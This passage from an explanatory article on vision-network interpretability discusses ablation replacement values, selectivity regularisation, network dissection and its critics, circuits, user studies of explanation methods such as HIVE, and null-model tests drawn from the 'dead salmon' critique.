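| Values from a random other picture | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Best constant | 0 | 0.25 |

In the second column, ablating with zeros makes y 0 for every picture, which harms performance only on pictures with wheels. Ablating with means makes y 1 for every picture, which harms performance only on pictures without wheels. An experimenter who tested only photographs of cars would therefore find a total loss with zeros and no loss with means, although both ablations remove exactly the same information.

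The best constants make y equal to 0.5 for every picture. The remaining damage of 0.25 is unavoidable for a network that has no information about whether there is a wheel. The other 0.25 in the first three rows comes from the replacement.

In a deep network, each kind of replacement can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training:

- Zero is an ordinary value for a unit that is usually silent. But if a unit's activation normally lies between 4 and 6, zero is far outside its range.
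- The mean may be a value that the unit never takes. If a unit is at 10 on 1% of images and at 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.1. Filling a whole activation map with that value creates a faint signal everywhere.
- A value from another image is realistic by itself but may not fit the other units. The wheel unit may be active at a position where the rest of the layer responds to sky.
- The best constant does the least damage of any constant, but it may also be a value that the unit never produces. Because it acts like a small adjustment to the next layer's biases, it can understate how much the original network relied on the unit.

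Measured damage thus mixes lost information with disruption, much as grey patches do when a tester removes pixels from an image.

No replacement value is clearly best. Ghorbani and Zou used the mean because it preserves the average signal that reaches the next layer. Morcos and colleagues found that the mean did significantly more harm than zero when they cumulatively ablated convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, even though they calculated a separate mean for each position in the activation map. The first column of the table shows how this can happen. On a picture without wheels, setting a to 0.5 adds false evidence of a wheel, whereas zero is the correct value.

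Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this result in general. In their ReLU networks trained with dropout, setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean, especially in the second layer. With a penalty on large weights instead of dropout, the mean sometimes did less damage. The dropout result makes sense if damage depends on which values later layers received during training, since dropout sets units to zero throughout training.

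It therefore seems wise to repeat an important ablation with at least two replacement values. Comparing the result with that of ablating random units also helps, but only if those units were active. Zeroing a unit that already outputs zero changes nothing, so random units can be a poor control for strongly active ones.

### From damage to function

Even if an ablation avoids all these problems and shows that a part is necessary for only one task, we can't conclude that the part performs that task. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this kind of reasoning on a simulated microprocessor, the MOS 6502, whose design engineers understand completely. They ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and disabled one transistor at a time. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game from starting but not the other two.

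The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, that aren't specific to any game. Removing one damaged only Donkey Kong because that game happened to depend on the transistor's operation in a way that the others didn't. The damage was real, but it didn't reveal the transistor's function, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake. Likewise, a unit whose removal hurts "bedroom" need not detect anything about bedrooms.

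Network dissection offers a partial answer because it labels units without using the ablation results. For example, the four units that mattered most for "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. These labels could have been unrelated to ski resorts, so their relevance is evidence that the units contribute by detecting these things.

But the two measurements are not fully independent. Zeroing a unit changes nothing on images where its output is already zero, so any damage must fall on classes whose images activate it. Removing a snow unit, for example, can hardly hurt classes without snow. Part of the match between a unit's label and the classes hurt by removing it is therefore automatic, though the size of the loss is not. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity was closely related to the brightness of the screen, even though representing brightness wasn't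 their function. Even when a part correlates with something recognisable and is necessary for a particular behaviour, the obvious interpretation can be wrong.

A more demanding test is to predict the pattern of damage across many units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, suggest an example with units that respond to curves. If the network relies on these units individually, removing one should lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to how selective that unit is for curves. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a direction that combines several units to represent curves should do more damage than removing single units. Coincidence is much less likely to produce the predicted relationship across a whole layer than to produce one striking example.

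### Training for or against selectivity

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place. It can't show whether the network needed to develop such units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, investigated this by changing the training. They added the average class selectivity of the units to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (mean class selectivity)

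They averaged selectivity within each convolutional layer and then across layers, so that large layers wouldn't dominate. Training minimises the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The penalty didn't apply to the output layer, which has to be selective. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

For a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the results were:

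| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as with α = 0 |

Moderately reducing selectivity improved accuracy by two percentage points. Accuracy declined only when mean selectivity fell below about 0.10. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points. A network similar to VGG16 lost about 1 point when selectivity fell to a tenth of its original level.

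Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the lowest setting, and at α = 5 the ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether this was because units had become silent on most images, but most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs after accuracy had clearly dropped. Forcing more selectivity than training normally produces is therefore harmful, but the usual amount isn't necessarily harmful in every network, since reducing it improved accuracy only in the ResNet18.

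The penalty on selectivity might only rotate the network's axes, which could make each unit less selective without losing any information. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The maximum they found also fell as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved to other directions. In the last two convolutional layers, however, this maximum hardly changed, so the penalty there may mainly have spread selectivity over several units. This matters because many of the best-known ablation results come from the last convolutional layer.

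Unlike ablation, these experiments show that convolutional networks, at least the ones tested, can learn to classify images well with far less class selectivity in their units than ordinary training produces. But the experiments don't show that a network already trained in the ordinary way can do without its selective units. The AlexNet with the bed unit might have learned another solution under a different penalty, but the trained network still depended on that unit.

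Class selectivity also differs from selectivity for a concept. A unit that responds about equally to nearly every class has low class selectivity but may still detect horizontal edges very well. Leavitt and Morcos cite work from 2018 in which removing units selective for edge orientation harmed accuracy more than removing less selective ones. Their penalty targets units that favour one class, so we can learn little from its success about whether networks need detectors for edges, textures or objects that many classes share.

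## The dispute over whether these methods show how a model decides

Researchers who accept most of the experiments described so far still disagree about what the results show, partly because they want different things from an explanation. Some want to know which parts of a network a class depends on, others how those parts work together, and others what the model will do with a new photograph. A method that works well for one of these questions can be useless for another.

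### Do labelled units take part in the decision?

David Bau, Bolei Zhou, Antonio Torralba and their collaborators have the most confidence in single units. In 2020 Bau and colleagues concluded that the object detection in VGG-16's last convolutional layer is "not spurious", and that the detectors break scene recognition into simpler problems. On this view, the network recognises a ski resort by first finding snow, mountains, houses and trees. Different classes rely on different combinations of units, as expected if the units are reusable parts.

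The team used the labels to build a painting tool for an image generator, linking each object to the 20 units that match it best. When a user paints "dome" over a church steeple, the tool switches on the dome units there, and the generator draws a dome that suits the building. It would be hard to get this much control if the labels matched the units only by coincidence.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that the evidence that single units represent concepts is too weak. He says part of a model represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. The variable for mass in Newton's law of gravity meets the second condition, because a larger mass gives a larger predicted pull. A high IoU is evidence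 only that a unit meets the first condition.

Freiesleben doubts that units meet even the first condition well. The best examples from 2017 have an IoU of only about 0.3, and he finds no justification for the cut-off of 0.04. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit in ResNet, while up to 37 units match "airplane". On the second condition, he cites the 2018 ablations of single units, which by his summary lowered class performance by around 8% on average. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm.

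That inference is doubtful, because when units can replace one another, the losses from removing them one at a time don't sum to the loss from removing them together. Removing 20 units from VGG-16 reduced its accuracy at recognizing ski resorts almost to chance. Finding 37 units for one concept is evidence against each concept having its own unit, but not against a group of units representing the concept.

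Still, the ski resort result doesn't fully meet Freiesleben's second condition, because it measures how removing units affects a class rather than a concept. If some units represent snow, removing them should change the class scores in much the same way as painting the snow out of the photographs. Work on image generators comes closer to passing this test, since removing tree units removes trees from the images. Freiesleben calls that work a strong step in the right direction.

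He accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, partly because a network trained for one task often adapts easily to another. But networks also seem to use features that people don't. For example, a certain texture may be a reliable sign of a sweater, although nobody recognises sweaters by it.

### Claims that could turn out to be false

Leavitt and Morcos say that studying class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring", since networks can classify well with much less selectivity than usual. More broadly, they argue that an attractive picture gives people a feeling of understanding, and that researchers then neglect experiments that could prove them wrong.

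One of their examples, from Ferenc Huszár, is a unit that detects random noise. Suppose it responds most to the images that are most probable under the noise distribution. If the pixel values are independent and normally distributed, the most probable image is a grey square, with every value at its average. But a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noise image lies about √150,528 ≈ 388 standard deviations from the grey one. Synthesising the image that most activates the unit would therefore produce a grey square, which looks nothing like the noise the unit detects.

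Leavitt and Morcos also show how to improve a vague hypothesis. Nobody can test whether selective units are the "foundation" of a network, because "foundation" has no definite meaning here. The prediction that selective units exist is testable, but confirming it wouldn't show that the network uses them. It is better to predict that removing them lowers accuracy, and better still to predict a pattern of damage, as with the curve detectors.

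Leavitt and Morcos make a stronger case for better tests than against selective units. Their case against selective units concerns only class selectivity and rests mainly on specially trained networks. According to Freiesleben, a follow-up study found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in the images, but that increasing it could protect them against some deliberate attacks. Leavitt and Morcos also praise *GAN Dissection* as a good causal test, so they don't object to studying units if the experiment could prove the hypothesis wrong.

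### Reading the weights between units

Ablation can show that a unit matters without showing how later units use it. In the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed studying how later units use a unit by examining the network's weights. They study *circuits*, which are groups of units and the weights that connect them.

Their best-known example is a car detector in GoogLeNet. It gets part of its input from three units in the layer below, which detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite the car unit when they are in the upper part of its filter and inhibit it when they are in the lower part, while wheels do the opposite.

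In a simplified version of this arrangement with invented weights, a window counts +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and a wheel counts −1 at the top and +1 at the bottom.

| Picture | Windows add | Wheels add | Car unit after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Upside-down car | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| House with windows on two floors | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights show that the unit ignores upside-down cars, which we couldn't learn from the label "car" alone. Circuits are attractive mainly because they explain how the parts produce the result and let us make predictions we can check. Many other inputs also affect the car unit in the real network, so checking this prediction requires running a picture of an upside-down car through the network.

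Understanding a circuit depends on knowing what its units detect. Olah and colleagues relied heavily on synthesised images to find this out, and Freiesleben objects that such images vary with the starting point and settings used to make them. Three images synthesised for one unit appeared to show cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Olah and colleagues also found that, one layer above the car detector, the network spreads its car feature over several units that mainly detect other things, such as dogs. They attributed this to superposition. An account of the decision that names one unit per concept would fail at that layer, even if its account of the car detector is correct.

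Olah and colleagues also suggested that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If so, findings about one network would carry over to others. But Brown and colleagues found that single units in separately trained networks often don't match well.

### Replacing units with learned directions

If features don't line up with units, researchers could look for better directions in activation space before studying the weights. *Dictionary learning* does this by approximating a layer's activations as sums of a few learned patterns. Some methods learn the patterns with a sparse autoencoder, and others factorise the table of activations directly.

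The best human evidence for these directions comes from a study by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, in which 481 participants gave 16,835 responses and found learned patterns easier to recognise than single units. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 scored about the same when compared on single units, but ResNet-50 scored higher on learned patterns.

However, the patterns depend on the method that finds them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues avoided sparse autoencoders because the results are sensitive to the training settings and because the autoencoders can learn negative directions, which can't occur after a ReLU. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in this field, cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. Even when people can easily recognise a pattern, researchers therefore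 still need to test whether the network uses it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues partly tested this by estimating importance from gradients, but an ablation would be more direct.

### Building models that need no explanation afterwards

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and a user may not know which. Rudin also pointed out that a map of the image regions a network uses doesn't show how it uses them.

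This argument is strongest for tables of data, such as criminal records, where a short list of rules can be about as accurate as a complicated model. It is harder to make for photographs. Rudin helped develop ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird by comparing regions of the photograph with prototypes, small patches from the training images. Its explanation shows which regions resemble which prototypes, and its scores do come from these comparisons. But an ordinary convolutional network computes the similarity, and people may not see the resemblance.

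### Can people predict the model better?

One practical standard for an explanation is that it should help people predict what the model will do or notice when it is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 such studies with 50 participants each. They compared Grad-CAM with three models meant to be interpretable by design. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions, ProtoPNet uses prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

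In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw the explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct class. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also had to say which class the model had chosen. The team hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge. The table gives the results for photographs of birds.

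| Result | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed correct predictions | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed wrong predictions | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the correct class, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the correct class, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Identified the model's choice, model right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
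| Identified the model's choice, model wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time in the last four rows. The explanations made wrong predictions convincing more than half the time, and Grad-CAM was almost no help in finding the correct class when the model was wrong, which is when a user most needs help.

The BagNet result is a problem for Rudin's position because it shows that an explanation can be exactly faithful and still be too hard to read. BagNet chooses the class whose evidence map has the highest total, so participants only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue. They succeeded about half the time when the model was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong.

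With the prototype models, the problem was that participants and the model judged similarity differently. Participants' ratings of how similar two patches were had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores. They could follow a simple decision tree, answering 86.5% of questions about one correctly. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, so Kim and colleagues had reduced the task to the last two decisions.

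*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE treats these models unfairly. HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, sorts the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, although many of the models don't classify that way. These are reasonable complaints about the prototype results, but they don't explain the BagNet result. Most of HIVE's participants also knew little about machine learning, and trained users might do better. None of this evidence tests Rudin's short rule lists.

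Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured prediction more directly. Their 1,150 participants first studied images together with the model's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the model's output for new images without maps, which tested whether they had learned a general rule from the maps they had studied. One control group saw maps that highlighted visually striking regions and had nothing to do with the model.

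The team divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of people who had seen no maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

| Maps shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

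The husky model relied on the background, and Grad-CAM helped people notice this. By the third session, people using Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the model's outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% without maps. All the methods also helped somewhat with leaves, which people without training find hard to classify. In the ImageNet task, where the model had misclassified half of the images, no method helped.

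A likely reason is that the maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. Knowing the location is enough when a model relies on snow in the background, but the user learns very little when the model mistakes one object for another and the map highlights that object. Standard measures of faithfulness didn't predict which maps would be useful in these tasks, so a map with a good deletion score still needs to be tested on people.

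Leavitt and Morcos cite two earlier studies with similarly disappointing results. In the first, from 2017, saliency maps didn't help people predict the behavior of a model that answered questions about images. In the second, from 2020, the maps helped people only weakly in predicting a classifier's output.

Prediction is still an imperfect standard. A list of all the weights would be completely faithful, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the model's outputs. A person can also learn to predict those outputs from past ones without understanding how the model works.

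### Are the units of newer models easier to read?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine vision models by testing how well people could recognise what activates their units. People did no better with larger models or larger training sets, and the newest models seemed to have less readable units than older ones. These results count against the hope that more capable networks would develop clearer concepts.

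But a model whose units are hard to read may have clear features in other directions, as the comparison of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 suggests. In 2024, an automated version of the test found that models differ mainly in how many very unreadable units they have. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues suspect that superposition causes many of these, in which case scores for single units would understate how readable some models are. They tested only two old networks, so their study doesn't show whether newer models would catch up.

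### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, it found "active" spots. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that methods for explaining neural networks make similar mistakes when they give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

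The paper recommends comparing every finding with a *null model*, a system that lacks the mechanism in question. The simplest is the same network with random weights. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B random ones, and scores each explanation. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce the result, is then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

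With 20 random networks, none of which reaches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In one experiment, simple classifiers predicted whether a film review was positive, using the activations of BERT, a language model. They did better than guessing with every layer of the trained model, but their results for each layer were statistically indistinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 random versions of the model. Success at this task therefore isn't evidence of something the model learned. The result doesn't show that the trained layers lack the information, since some of it is already present in the words that enter the network.

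The paper's experiments are on language models, and vision researchers had already used several null models. Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights to test attribution maps, and Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's axes. Neither experiment tested an individual unit's label. A researcher could do that by comparing the unit's best IoU with the best IoU of units in random networks. The comparison would be fair because each random unit's best IoU would also be selected from 1,197 concepts. But testing 512 units with 20 random networks would still produce about 24 false positives, so the researcher would also need to correct for the number of units.

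Beating a random network is only a first step, because several incompatible explanations may all fit the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper problem, and proposes that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation must answer. If D measures the error of an answer, the error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

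The evidence identifies an explanation only if every rival has a higher error. The toy network with two wheel units shows that whether this happens depends on the questions asked. The table compares the network's output with the predictions of four explanations.

| Question | Network | Only a matters | Only b matters | Either is enough | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
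| No wheel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel, a removed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel, b removed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel, both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who only observes the network can't rule out any of the four explanations. Removing the two units one at a time rules out the first two, but not the false claim that neither unit matters. Only removing both together leaves a single explanation. Nobody can test every combination in a real layer with hundreds of units, so researchers have to report which explanations their experiments haven't ruled out.
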